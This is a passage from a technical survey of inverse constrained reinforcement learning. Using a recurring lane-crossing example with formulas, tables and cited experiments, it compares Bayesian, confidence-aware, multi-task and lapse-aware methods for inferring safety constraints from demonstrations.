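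The last column uses the standard Bayesian update for yes-or-no observations, which adds 1 to α for each "permitted". Ten observations change the first and third distributions a great deal but barely move the second. VICRL's network does not count observations in this way. It learns α and β by maximising

E_q[log P(demonstrations | φ)] − KL(q ‖ prior),

where q is the approximate posterior. The first term favours distributions that explain the demonstrations. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which penalises q for moving away from the prior. Starting from Beta(1, 1), for example, narrowing the distribution to Beta(50, 50) costs about 1.6 units of log-likelihood, so it has to improve the fit by more than that.

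Liu, Luo and colleagues approximate the second term by summing over the state-action pairs in the data. This sum does not pull the distribution back to the prior for actions that never appear in the data. The network may generalise sensibly to those actions, but it may also produce a narrow distribution where the distribution should be wide to reflect the lack of data.

They tested VICRL on five simulated robots, each with a limit on its horizontal position, and kept only demonstrations that respected the limit. The table compares VICRL with Anwar and colleagues' feasibility network, with results averaged over 100 test runs. "Reward" is the reward collected before any violation.

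| Robot | Runs with a violation, feasibility network | Runs with a violation, VICRL | Reward, feasibility network | Reward, VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 40% | 0% | 3,020 | 3,810 |
| Ant | 0% | 2% | 8,550 | 13,700 |
| Pendulum | 73% | 39% | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Walker | 19% | 7% | 127 | 93 |
| Swimmer | 88% | 59% | 64 | 191 |

VICRL usually did better, but it still violated the swimmer's constraint on more than half of runs. A method adapted from imitation learning did better on the swimmer, with violations on 42% of runs and a reward of 578, but it violated the pendulum's limit on every run.

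Liu, Luo and colleagues also added random noise to the robots' movements. The methods generally worked until the noise reached a threshold, such as 0.1 in their tests. Moderate noise sometimes reduced violations for methods that learn a single constraint, because it led them to learn a stricter one. Demonstrations that contained violations were harder for all the methods, but the feasibility network handled them better than VICRL did.

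Liu, Luo and colleagues attribute VICRL's lower violation rates to the agent having to satisfy all the constraints sampled from the distribution. Under this requirement, a more uncertain estimate restricts the agent more. The lowest of ten sampled feasibility values averages about 0.09 under Beta(1, 1) and 0.42 under Beta(50, 50), although both distributions have a mean of 0.5.

### Constraints at a chosen confidence

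Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier Bayesian methods, including BICRL and VICRL, return only the mean constraint. The mean isn't guaranteed to be strict enough, and it is the same for Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50). Their method, CA-ICRL, lets the user choose a confidence level and aims to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

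Suppose, for example, that an analyst's estimate of the minimum gap required between cars follows a bell curve with a mean of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 5. A gap of 20 metres has only a 50% chance of being enough, while a gap of 26.4 metres has a 90% chance. If more demonstrations reduce the standard deviation to 1 metre, a gap of 21.3 metres also has a 90% chance, so the constraint can be looser without reducing safety.

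CA-ICRL applies this to the feasibility of a whole trajectory. For a confidence of 90%, it uses the value φ* that satisfies

P(φ(τ) ≥ φ*) = 0.9.

φ* is 0.10 for Beta(1, 1) and 0.44 for Beta(50, 50), so the unfamiliar trajectory faces the stricter constraint. Below a confidence of 50%, the effect reverses. At 30%, φ* is 0.70 for Beta(1, 1) and 0.53 for Beta(50, 50), so the method is more permissive toward the unfamiliar trajectory.

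To make the distribution depend on the amount of data, the network compares a trajectory with every demonstration. Each comparison adds a fractional count to the evidence for the trajectory's feasibility and another to the evidence against it. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, if every demonstration adds a full count for feasibility and none against, φ* at 90% confidence rises from 0.10 with no demonstrations to 0.81 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred.

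Subramanian and colleagues train the network by replacing the ordinary feasibility in the maximum-entropy likelihood with φ*. The likelihood then depends on the distribution only through φ*, which weakens the link between the confidence level and actual probability. If a feasibility of 0.5 fits the demonstrations best, the network can produce Beta(50, 50) when the user asks for 50% confidence and roughly Beta(56, 44) when the user asks for 90%. Both give φ* = 0.5, so the learned constraint would be the same. The limited counts from each demonstration restrict such shifts, but the training objective does not rule them out.

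Subramanian and colleagues tested CA-ICRL on five simulated robots with random movement noise, setting the confidence to 70% and repeating each experiment 50 times. The rate of violations fell below 30% on every robot except the pendulum, where CA-ICRL still did better than the other methods. On the walker, with 150 demonstrations, they compared confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Higher confidence led to fewer violations but less reward, and they found that 70% to 80% usually gave the best balance.

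The violation rate is only an indirect check on confidence. If a learned limit is slightly too loose, an agent that always goes up to it will break the true rule on every trip, while a more cautious agent may never break it. A direct check would be to repeat the inference on many sets of demonstrations and count how often the learned constraint was at least as strict as the true one.

CA-ICRL can also indicate when to collect more demonstrations. The user sets a confidence level and a minimum reward, and the method trains a policy under the constraint it infers at that confidence level. If the policy's reward is below the minimum, the user adds demonstrations and tries again. On the walker at 80% confidence, reward increased as demonstrations rose from 100 to 200 and 300, while violations eventually fell below 20% in all three cases. Raising the minimum reward from 1,000 to 2,000 also increased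 the number of demonstrations required.

This test cannot show whether the target is achievable. If the permitted road is worth 0, the user requires a reward of 1, and crossing really is forbidden, then the rule makes the target unreachable. The user would keep collecting demonstrations even though no number of them would help.

Subramanian and colleagues also define feasibility as the share of people who would judge a trajectory safe. Under this definition, Beta(50, 50) means about half of people would call the trajectory unsafe. Each of them might consider the rule absolute, so an intermediate feasibility can reflect disagreement between people or a soft rule.

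### Measuring and reducing uncertainty

According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Xu and Liu (2024) measure uncertainty by comparing several versions of a constraint network, each with some connections randomly switched off. If two versions both give an action a feasibility of 0.5, the measure is zero because they agree. If one gives 0 and the other gives 1, their average is still 0.5, but the measure is log 2 (about 0.69), the maximum for two versions. Xu and Liu then generate more trajectories to reduce this disagreement.

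The more recent *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* uses uncertainty to choose informative new demonstrations, and reaches higher accuracy with far fewer demonstrations than methods that ignore uncertainty. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) infers risk from videos of people, based on the places they avoid and subtle signs such as detours. Its prior comes from a large language model, which supplies information about how pairs of objects interact. Such a prior can help in places that the demonstrations barely cover, although the risk estimates there then depend mostly on the language model.

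The approximations can also be overconfident. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* criticises an earlier method for learning rewards because it ties the posterior to one estimate of the best policy, which makes the posterior much too narrow. The same error would be dangerous in a constraint. If the standard deviation for the minimum gap between cars should be 5 metres but the approximation gives 1, the analyst would choose 21.3 metres and report 90% confidence, when the actual probability that this gap is long enough would be 60%.

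## From 2023: telling a hard constraint from a large penalty

Most of the methods so far learn from demonstrators who face the same choice again and again. An analyst who watches these repeated choices can become nearly certain that a driver has some reason not to cross the line, but learns only slowly whether a larger gain would change the driver's mind.

### Easy refusals and hard ones

As the thousand clean trips showed, refusals at a low temptation hardly distinguish a ban from a penalty of 10. If a driver refuses to cross on 100 trips at a temptation of 1, the record favours the ban by a factor of only 1.01. If a flood then slows the permitted road so much that crossing would earn 12 more, a driver facing a penalty of 10 would refuse only 12% of the time, so a single refusal favours the ban by a factor of 8.4. At a temptation of 1, reaching that factor would take about 17,000 refusals.

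In general, N refusals at temptation g favour a ban over a penalty w by a factor of (1 + exp(g − w))ᴺ. If the analyst discards a penalty once this factor reaches 20, then 100 refusals at a temptation of 1 rule out penalties below 4.5, and 1,000 refusals rule out those below 6.8. Collecting ten times as many refusals therefore raises the limit by about 2.3, as does raising the temptation by 2.3 with the same number of refusals.

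However, a refusal is weak evidence against penalties well above the temptation. A driver with a penalty of 20 would refuse at a temptation of 12 99.97% of the time. Refusals can raise the smallest plausible penalty, but the probability of a ban still depends on the prior. In the table, the analyst starts with a 50% probability of a ban and spreads the other 50% evenly over penalties from 0 to an upper limit.

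| Record | Probability of a ban, penalties up to 20 | Probability of a ban, penalties up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 refusals at temptation 1 | 59% | 52% |
| 10,000 refusals at temptation 1 | 68% | 53% |
| One refusal at temptation 12 | 71% | 53% |
| One refusal at temptation 19 | 94% | 55% |

Errors in the nominal reward also change how strongly a refusal supports a ban. If crossing during the flood was actually worth only 8 more to the driver, the refusal favours the ban over a penalty of 10 by a factor of 1.14, not 8.4. A cut-off on the fitted penalty, like the one Glazier and colleagues used to label constraints as hard, cannot make up for this missing evidence.

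### A penalty that depends on the task

The Lagrange multiplier explains why a single task is so uninformative. Suppose a maximum-entropy driver may cross on at most a share ε of trips, and would cross more often without this budget. The penalty that produces exactly the same behaviour is

λ = g + log[(1 − ε)/ε].

For a budget of 1.8%, the matching penalty is g + 4, where g is the temptation. The driver therefore behaves exactly like one with a fixed penalty of 5 when the temptation is 1, and like one with a fixed penalty of 12 when it is 8.

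| Driver | Crossings at temptation 1 | At temptation 8 | At temptation 12 | Penalty that fits each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 | 1.8% | 95% | 99.9% | 5, 5, 5 |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.01% | 12% | 88% | 10, 10, 10 |
| Budget of 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 5, 12, 16 |
| Ban | 0% | 0% | 0% | No finite value |

An analyst with records from several tasks could fit a penalty to each task and compare the results. The fitted penalty stays the same across tasks if the demonstrator faced a fixed penalty, but rises with the gain from violating the constraint if the demonstrator had a budget. This comparison only works if the records contain violations.

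Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the equivalence within one task for any finite number of states and actions. They write the agent's objective as reward minus a regulariser, a term (usually negative entropy) that makes the agent spread its choices. If the regulariser is strictly convex, as negative entropy is, the constrained agent has the same best policy as an unconstrained agent with reward r − λc. The proof relies on Slater's condition, which in its usual form requires at least one policy that stays strictly within the budget.

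A ban fails that condition because its threshold is zero and costs cannot be negative, so no policy can have a cost below the threshold. In the formula, λ grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

Without a regulariser, the equivalence is weaker for budgets too. A driver who optimises perfectly, with a budget of 10% and a temptation of 1, crosses on exactly 10% of trips. Under a penalty instead, the driver would always cross if the penalty were below 1 and never cross if it were above 1. At a penalty of exactly 1, the two roads are equally good, so 10% is only one of many optimal rates.

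### The same rule after the rewards change

Liu and colleagues use their pair of paths to show what can go wrong when a learner reuses a penalty in a new task. The shortest path, worth 10, passes through a certain state, but the demonstrator always takes the other path, which is worth 9 and avoids that state. Either a ban on the state or a penalty of 1 + η for entering it, where η is any positive number, would explain this choice.

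Now the reward for the second path falls to 9 − 2η. An agent under the ban still takes that path. An agent with the penalty takes the shortest path, because 10 − (1 + η) = 9 − η is greater than 9 − 2η. With η = 0.5, for instance, the penalty is 1.5, but the shortest path's advantage before the penalty has risen from 1 to 2.

The example assumes a demonstrator who never makes mistakes. A maximum-entropy agent with β = 1 and a penalty of 1.5 would enter the state on 38% of trips in the original task, so ten trips without an entry would have a probability of less than 1%. Demonstrations from such an agent would rule out very small values of η but not a penalty of 10. With that penalty, the two explanations would predict different behavior at a temptation of 12 instead of 2.

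Liu and colleagues describe the difference as one of inductive bias, the assumptions a learner uses to go beyond its data. The original demonstrations don't show which agent is more like the demonstrator, who might well have entered the state for a gain of 2.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse of the usual problem, in which the constraints are known and the reward is unknown. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two actions with rewards 0 and 2, and may take the better one at most 75% of the time. It would take that action 88% of the time without the limit, so it takes it 75% of the time, the most allowed. Any difference in reward of at least 1.1, even 20, would produce the same behavior. An analyst who ignores the limit would conclude that the difference is exactly 1.1.

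Their general theorem describes all the rewards that explain a given behaviour. With entropy and no limit in force, the behaviour determines the reward up to "potential shaping", which adds reward for being in a state and subtracts it later, so the best policy stays the same. When the agent is right at the limit, the analyst can also add any positive multiple of the constraint's cost to the reward without changing the behaviour. But this addition can change the behaviour once the limit changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that learned rewards are guaranteed to produce the right behaviour under all limits, and under small changes in how actions lead to new states, only if the analyst has recovered the true reward up to a constant.

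They tested this on a 36-cell grid with two goal cells and two restricted areas, using the demonstrator's exact behaviour instead of a sample. They then removed the restrictions and measured how far each learner fell short of the demonstrator's best possible score, which combines reward and entropy.

| Learner | Cells that could have a reward | Shortfall with the restrictions | Shortfall without them |
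|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the restrictions | 20 on the border | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Knows the restrictions | All 36 | Almost 0 | 0.002 |
| Ignores the restrictions | 20 on the border | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the restrictions | All 36 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The learner in the last row came close in the original task because its reward could reproduce the effect of the restrictions, but it did worst of all once they were removed. The first learner did best because the border cells left it too little freedom to confuse the reward with the restrictions or with potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this into a condition that an analyst can check in advance, provided the environment's dynamics and the constraints' costs are known.

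The same difficulty arises when the reward is known and the constraint is not. An analyst can learn at most the combined quantity r − λc from one task. Subtracting r leaves λc, where λ could be the weight of a fixed penalty or the multiplier on a budget constraint.

### One constraint shared by several tasks

A natural response is to observe the same rule in several tasks. In 2023, Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, gave the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making toast or cleaning the dishes. Their method assumes that the tasks have different known rewards but share the same environment and the same constraint. Like Gaurav and colleagues' procedure, it alternates between two steps. J(π, c) is again the average total cost of policy π, and Eₖ is the demonstrator's policy in task k:

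1. For each task k, train a policy πₖ that maximises that task's reward while keeping J(πₖ, c) ≤ 0.
2. Choose a new cost function c that makes the sum of J(πₖ, c) − J(Eₖ, c) over all tasks as large as possible, while keeping every demonstrator within the threshold.

The second step uses the policies from all earlier rounds, with a regulariser to prevent abrupt changes in c. A single cost function has to separate learners from demonstrators in every task. If nobody has a reason to enter a room in one task, a demonstrator in another task may walk through it and show that it is open.

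Kim and colleagues tested this with a four-legged robot in a maze of 100 cells. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1. Each of ten tasks had its goal in a different cell of the right-hand column. A network trained on data from one task found every wall but also marked 15 open cells as walls, including seven of the ten goals. Averaging ten separately trained networks did not fix this. A network trained on all ten tasks together classified all 100 cells correctly.

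They also state when the demonstrations determine the constraint uniquely, up to its scale. There must be as many different optimal demonstrators as state-action pairs, or 648 for a grid with 81 cells and eight moves. Each demonstrator must exactly reach the constraint's limit, and none can be a mixture of the others. Each must also take every possible action with nonzero probability. A driver who never crosses fails this last requirement, so the result does not cover a strict ban.

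The threshold of zero does not make the constraint hard here either, because Kim and colleagues allow costs between −1 and 1. A step with a cost of −0.5 can offset another with a cost of 0.5, so the constraint is still a budget.

Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too ambitious for realistic problems, so they also offer a weaker guarantee. If tasks come at random from a fixed distribution and the learner has seen enough of them, its policies will on average earn almost as much reward as the demonstrators and incur hardly any more of the true cost. The number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with the inverse square of the permitted error. But a good average can hide mistakes on rare tasks where breaking the constraint is tempting. If one trip in a thousand involves an injured passenger, a mistake confined to those trips adds only a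 thousandth of its size to the average.

For a single task, a similar guarantee holds even when the demonstrator is not optimal. The learner gets at least as much reward as the demonstrator and, with enough training, violates the true constraint at most slightly more. In a test with noisy demonstrations, the learner earned more reward than the demonstrator and was just as safe, although the constraint it learned was not exactly the true one. The guarantee applies to the learner's behavior, which can be good even when the learned constraint is imperfect.

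The method also fits a separate Lagrange multiplier for each task, but comparing these multipliers can't show whether the demonstrator has a fixed penalty for breaking the rule. The method requires the learner to stay within the same threshold in every task, so the multiplier has to rise with the reward for breaking the rule, even if the demonstrator's penalty is fixed.

### Staying between the demonstrations

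*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also uses several tasks but does not require knowing the tasks' rewards. It assumes that every demonstrator stays within the same unknown budgets, and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from other cars. Any mixture of two policies that are within the budgets is also within them, because its average costs lie between theirs. The learner can therefore safely use any policy whose average features are a mixture of the demonstrated ones.

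If one demonstrator never crosses the line and another crosses on 10% of trips, a rate of 4% must be safe as long as the other features match the same mixture of the two demonstrators. A rate of 12% might not be safe. Lindner and colleagues prove that the policies matching such mixtures form the largest set anyone can guarantee is safe, since for every policy outside it, some rewards and constraints fit all the demonstrations but rule that policy out.

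This guarantee holds even if the demonstrators are not optimal, but it doesn't distinguish a ban from a large penalty. At a temptation of 1, a driver with a penalty of 10 crosses so rarely that the safe set is practically the same as for a driver under a ban. The learner would then refuse to cross at every temptation, including those at which the demonstrator would cross.

Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues show that this loss in performance disappears with enough varied demonstrations if rewards are linear in the features, new rewards come from the same distribution as the old ones, and the demonstrators are optimal or follow a version of the maximum-entropy model. This can take many demonstrations, because they may have to cover every corner of the true safe set. Kim and colleagues' learner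 can go further beyond the demonstrations because it makes the stronger assumptions that rewards are known and constraints belong to a limited class.

Lindner and colleagues also prove that one shared penalty cannot always explain two tasks with the same constraint, even if both rewards are known. For the perfectly optimising driver with a budget of 10%, crossing on 10% of trips is optimal only if the penalty is exactly 1 when the temptation is 1, and exactly 8 when the temptation is 8. Kim and colleagues point out that this result does not affect their method, because it scales the shared cost separately for each task.

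In experiments on 10-by-10 grids, Lindner and colleagues compared their method with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning. One version was given the demonstrators' rewards and learned only a shared penalty. They tested each method on similar tasks, on tasks with new goals, and on grids where movement was no longer partly random. Their method stayed within the limits in all three settings, and none of the three versions of inverse reinforcement learning did.

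They also used a driving simulator in which the learner saw only left and right turns at a four-way junction and then had to drive straight on. With about 200 demonstrations, their method was safe and earned high rewards, although it sometimes found no suitable policy and stood still before the junction. Crashes also lowered the reward, and the inverse reinforcement learning methods usually avoided them, but these methods often broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. Violations became much more frequent when the reward changed. Lindner and colleagues suggest this happened because the learned penalty was no longer the right size.

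One would expect a multiplier to fail this way in a new task. But the researchers generated the demonstrations with fixed limits, so the results do not show whether human drivers treat speed limits as budgets, bans or penalties.

### Separating the task from the rule

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, start from a single task with an unknown reward. They learn the demonstrator's overall reward and divide it into two parts:

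overall reward = task reward + constraint reward.

The analyst chooses the features that the task reward may use, such as the distance to the goal. The method looks for the task reward that uses only these features and whose policy is closest to the demonstrator's, and attributes the rest to the constraint. In a new task, the learner receives a new task reward and treats that remainder as a cost. The limit on the cost is the highest value it reaches at any step of the demonstrations, and the learner fits a new Lagrange multiplier to stay within that limit.

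In the main test, a simulated robot carried an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, and Jang and colleagues tested it in 6,000 new situations with three kinds of object. The best success rate was 89.1%. The competing methods' success rates dropped sharply with new objects. In a separate test on 100 simple reaching tasks, the learned constraint had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while the constraints from other methods still reflected much of the task. A real robot arm trained with the bar also carried a T-shaped object.

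Jang and colleagues do not prove that their division is correct, and it can go wrong when the rule works directly against the goal. Suppose a driver saves time worth 1 by crossing, faces a penalty of 5, and crosses on 1.8% of trips. The analyst lets the method assign time any value of zero or more. Any positive value would make the task policy cross on more than half of trips, so a value of zero matches the demonstrator most closely. The method then attributes the whole gap of 4 between the penalty and the value of the time saved to the constraint, which understates the true penalty by 1, the value of the time saved.

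Fitting a new multiplier can make up for a penalty that is too small. But the limit then determines how strict the rule is, as in Anwar and colleagues' transfer tests, and Jang and colleagues set that limit by assuming that everything in the demonstrations is acceptable.

### Whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is enough

In 2024, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth questioned whether the separate multiplier is necessary in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Training usually has three nested levels: the learner looks for a policy, the multiplier λ adjusts to the budget, and the cost function c adjusts to the demonstrations. But if every positive multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed, learning λ and c separately gives the same result as learning their product λc. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can find this product by adding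 a learned term to the known reward.

They tested the idea on the five simulated robots that Liu, Luo and colleagues had used for VICRL, training each version five times. Even a basic version generally broke the rules less often than Anwar and colleagues' feasibility network. Hugessen and colleagues then penalised high costs on demonstrated steps, estimated future reward and future cost with separate networks, and regularly reset the last layer of the cost estimator. With these changes, the method also earned significantly more reward than the feasibility network. Most of the improvement came from the penalty on demonstrated steps.

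Individual training runs varied a great deal, and the comparison was confounded because Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the one used for the feasibility network. They tried the older method with the new algorithm, but it performed poorly. They conclude that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can be competitive, not that it is always better.

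Liu and colleagues accept that the simpler method makes training more stable, but object that its result may not carry over to new environments. Their example with the two paths is meant to show this. Hugessen and colleagues argue that the simpler method loses nothing, because the function it learns is the same as a conventional constraint except for its scale. In a new task, the learner can treat that function as a cost and fit a new multiplier.

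The disagreement is mostly about how to use the learned function. Suppose a demonstrator crosses on 1.8% of trips when the temptation is 1, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a cost of 5 for crossing. If the temptation rises to 8, an agent that subtracts this cost as a fixed penalty will nearly always cross. An agent that keeps the demonstrator's average cost of 0.09 as its budget will multiply the cost by 2.4 and still cross on 1.8% of trips. An agent with a budget of zero will never cross.

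Liu and colleagues add that turning the learned reward back into a cost function requires the correct multiplier, and finding it may be no easier than solving the original problem. This objection seems less serious, since dividing a cost and its threshold by the same number leaves the constraint unchanged. But the threshold for the new task is still unknown. Hugessen and colleagues showed that the simpler method can reproduce constrained behaviour in the original task, but did not test whether its constraints transfer to other tasks.

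### Choosing what to demonstrate

An analyst who can request demonstrations can choose informative tasks. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* chooses each start and goal using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. It samples several plausible constraints from this model and finds the most uncertain point on each one's boundary. It then places the start and goal so that the shortest route between them would probably cross the forbidden region at that point. The demonstrator has to go around the region, so the path follows the boundary where it is most uncertain.

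For three obstacle shapes and a simulated vehicle, the learned constraints classified between 99.6% and 100% of 2,500 test points correctly. With randomly chosen starts and goals, accuracy was between 94.9% and 99.1%. For a simulated quadcopter, accuracy rose from 94.2% to 99.2%. Most of the remaining errors were close to the boundaries.

These demonstrations are good for locating a boundary but poorly suited to testing how strict it is. The method places the start and goal as close to the uncertain point as it safely can, which keeps the detour short. Suppose the obstacle is a circle with a radius of 1, and the start and goal are two points on its edge joined by a straight line that passes 0.1 inside the circle. Going round is only about 0.03 longer than going through. If the two points were on opposite sides of the circle, going round would be about 1.14 longer than going through. Even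 a small penalty can explain the first detour, so these demonstrations may be among the worst for ruling out a penalty.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses an inferred constraint to build a safety filter, which checks each action a controller proposes and changes it as little as possible if it would be unsafe. The filter uses a control barrier function, which is positive in the safe region. From any state in that region, some available action must be able to keep the system inside. The method adapts Kim and colleagues' approach to learn to label states as safe or unsafe, then trains the barrier function on those labels. On four simulated systems, the filters performed about as well as ones trained with the true labels. The experiments used one task at a time, and the paper describes the multi-task version only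 as a straightforward extension.

A filter of this kind makes every rule absolute, because it does not consider the reward. The label for each state comes from a network whose output settles at

(learner visits − demonstrator visits) / (learner visits + demonstrator visits),

if it fits the data perfectly. The state counts as unsafe when this exceeds a threshold, which was between 0.3 and 0.6 in the experiments. If a learner crosses the line on 73% of trips and the demonstrator on 1.8%, the output is 0.95. The filter would then block every crossing, although the demonstrator may only have a penalty of 5. That might be what an engineer wants from a safety system, but it is a decision about how to use the rule, and the demonstrations do not establish that the rule is absolute.

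None of these methods deliberately varies the gain from breaking a rule to test whether a large enough gain would make the demonstrator break it. Kim and colleagues' ten goals and Lindner and colleagues' random rewards change this gain, but only as a side effect of changing the task. Their demonstrators were also computer policies with fixed limits, so the researchers had already decided how they would respond. Kim and colleagues mention 2017 work by Amin, Jiang and Singh where the learner can choose the demonstrator's tasks, which could allow a more direct test.

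In the two-road example, an analyst could slow the permitted road in stages, raising the temptation from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. A driver with a penalty of 10 would refuse on more than 99% of trips up to a temptation of 4, then cross on 12% of trips at 8 and almost always at 16. A driver on a budget would cross at the same low rate throughout. A single refusal at 16 would make any penalty below about 13 implausible. Only a still larger temptation could then distinguish a ban from a higher penalty.

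## 2022 to 2026: demonstrators who sometimes break the rule

Suppose the driver makes 100 trips at a temptation of 1 and crosses the solid line on two of them. Under a strict ban, this record has a likelihood of zero. But a driver under no rule would have crossed about 73 times, so something usually keeps this driver in lane, and the analyst has to explain the two exceptions.

### Four explanations of a crossing

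The crossings may be bad luck, as when a careful driver slides over the line on ice. They may be lapses, in which a driver accepts the rule but fails to apply it, perhaps because a passenger is talking. The driver may have broken the rule deliberately because crossing seemed worth it. Or the driver may follow a different rule from the one the analyst assumes. For example, a model that omits the Highway Code's exception for stationary vehicles would count some legal crossings as violations. A record that pools many drivers may also include a few who follow no rule at all.

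Every row in this table predicts two crossings in 100 trips at a temptation of 1.

| Explanation | Crossings at temptation 5 | Crossings at temptation 12 | Chance that a driver who has just crossed does so again at temptation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck: the car slides over on 2% of trips | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Lapses: the driver forgets a ban on 2.7% of trips | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2% |
| Price: the driver has a penalty of 4.9 | 53% | 99.9% | 2% |
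| Different rules: 2.7% of drivers have no rule, the rest a ban | 2.7% | 2.7% | 73% |

A driver who treats crossing as a soft cost crosses more often when the temptation grows, and repeated trips by the same person reveal a driver without a rule. Bad luck and lapses look almost the same in the table, but a recording of the steering wheel could distinguish them. A driver with a budget for crossings is harder to identify, because this driver's crossing rate also stays at 2% when every trip becomes more tempting. However, this driver crosses on the most tempting trips, while lapses occur at nearly the same rate on all trips.

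The methods described so far cover some of these explanations. McPherson and colleagues' chance constraints allow for bad luck, as does any method whose model of the environment includes random slips. MESC-IRL and BICRL can represent a penalty for breaking the rule, and Gaurav and colleagues' method can represent a budget. None of them has a separate term for lapses. The maximum-entropy driver makes mistakes, but these become more common as the temptation approaches the penalty. A lapse doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, because the driver has forgotten the rule.

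### A lapse or a price

The two-route example shows how much depends on this difference. The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from the literature.

For a driver with a penalty w, the formula for the two routes gives a crossing rate of 2% at a temptation of 1 when

w = 1 + log(98/2) = 4.9.

Now suppose instead that the driver accepts a ban but forgets it with probability q on each trip, and then behaves like a driver without a rule. The crossing rate at temptation g is

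P(cross) = q / (1 + exp(−g)).

At a temptation of 1, a driver without a rule crosses on 73.1% of trips, so q must be 0.02/0.731, or 2.7%.

Both models give the record the same likelihood. Ten thousand more trips at the same temptation would not distinguish them, since both predict the same crossing rate. At a temptation of 12, the driver with the penalty crosses on 99.9% of trips, and the driver with lapses on 2.7%, so a single trip would be strong evidence. A refusal would favour the ban with lapses by a factor of about 1,200, and a crossing would favour the penalty by about 37.

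Many combinations of lapse rate and penalty fit the original record just as well. A driver who forgets the rule on 2% of trips and has a penalty of 6.2 on the others also crosses twice in a hundred trips. If the lapse rate is 2.70% instead of 2.74%, the matching penalty is 9.2, and this driver would cross on 94% of trips at a temptation of 12. To tell this driver from one with a ban, the analyst would need to know the lapse rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and 100 trips are too few to estimate it that precisely. Independent evidence about lapses, such as how often the same driver forgets to signal, might narrow the range but is very unlikely to be precise enough.

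### Rules with a compliance rate

The closest thing to a lapse model comes from research on learning task specifications, which are yes-or-no conditions on a whole trajectory. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, assume that a demonstrator satisfies the specification with some average probability p. If an agent choosing random actions would satisfy it with probability u, the likelihood of a trajectory τ is

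P(τ) = P_random(τ) × p/u if τ satisfies the specification,

P(τ) = P_random(τ) × (1 − p)/(1 − u) if it does not.

A violation is therefore unlikely but possible, and the rule remains absolute. In the two-route example, a random driver crosses half the time. If p = 0.98, a record of 98 permitted trips and two crossings is about 7 × 10²⁵ times more probable under the rule against crossing than under random driving. If the recorded share of violations is representative, the logarithm of this factor is the number of demonstrations times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's compliance rate, p, and the random agent's, u. The algorithm searches for the specification with the largest divergence among those the demonstrator satisfies at least as often as a random agent does.

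Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prefer yes-or-no rules partly because learned rewards can fail after small changes to the environment. In their example, a robot has to reach a charging tile without touching lava. They learned a reward with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and an agent that optimised it avoided the lava. When they removed one charging tile from the grid, the best path under the same reward went through the lava.

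Their model does not separate lapses from bad luck, because p covers every reason for failure. It also leaves out the nominal reward and assumes that the demonstrator's only aim is to satisfy the specification. It therefore compares the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random, not with one whose reward gives it a reason to break the rule. If drivers avoided a road only because it was much longer, the model would still infer a rule against it. To apply the idea to drivers with a known goal, an analyst would have to replace the random agent with the nominal one, as in the calculation of q above.

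A cruder approach counts violations. The basic algorithm in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) keeps a list of possible obligations and prohibitions, and permanently removes an obligation after one violation. The extended version keeps a candidate if its ratio of compliances to violations exceeds a threshold. The driver's record has a ratio of 49, so a threshold of 10 keeps the rule and a threshold of 50 drops it. The ratio does not account for how much the driver would have gained by crossing, so 98 easy refusals count the same as 98 difficult ones.

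People seem to consider the gain as well. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) compares the inferences people draw from behaviour with those of a Bayesian model in which both desires and norms influence actions. The model predicted people's judgements very well, but versions that left out either desires or norms did not. Before they saw anyone act, many participants were already certain that the norm existed, which made it hard to detect an increase in belief after compliance but easier to detect a decrease after a violation.

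A learner can also miss a rule because it is hard to follow. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), a simulated learner watched three experienced agents who shared a set of norms, and it acquired most of those norms within 300 steps. But one norm obliged the cleaner to clean a dirty river, and such obligations gave observers little evidence. The learner often inferred that a norm did not exist when it was only hard to satisfy. In most cases it also inferred norms that the experienced agents did not hold.

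### Adding violations to the demonstrations

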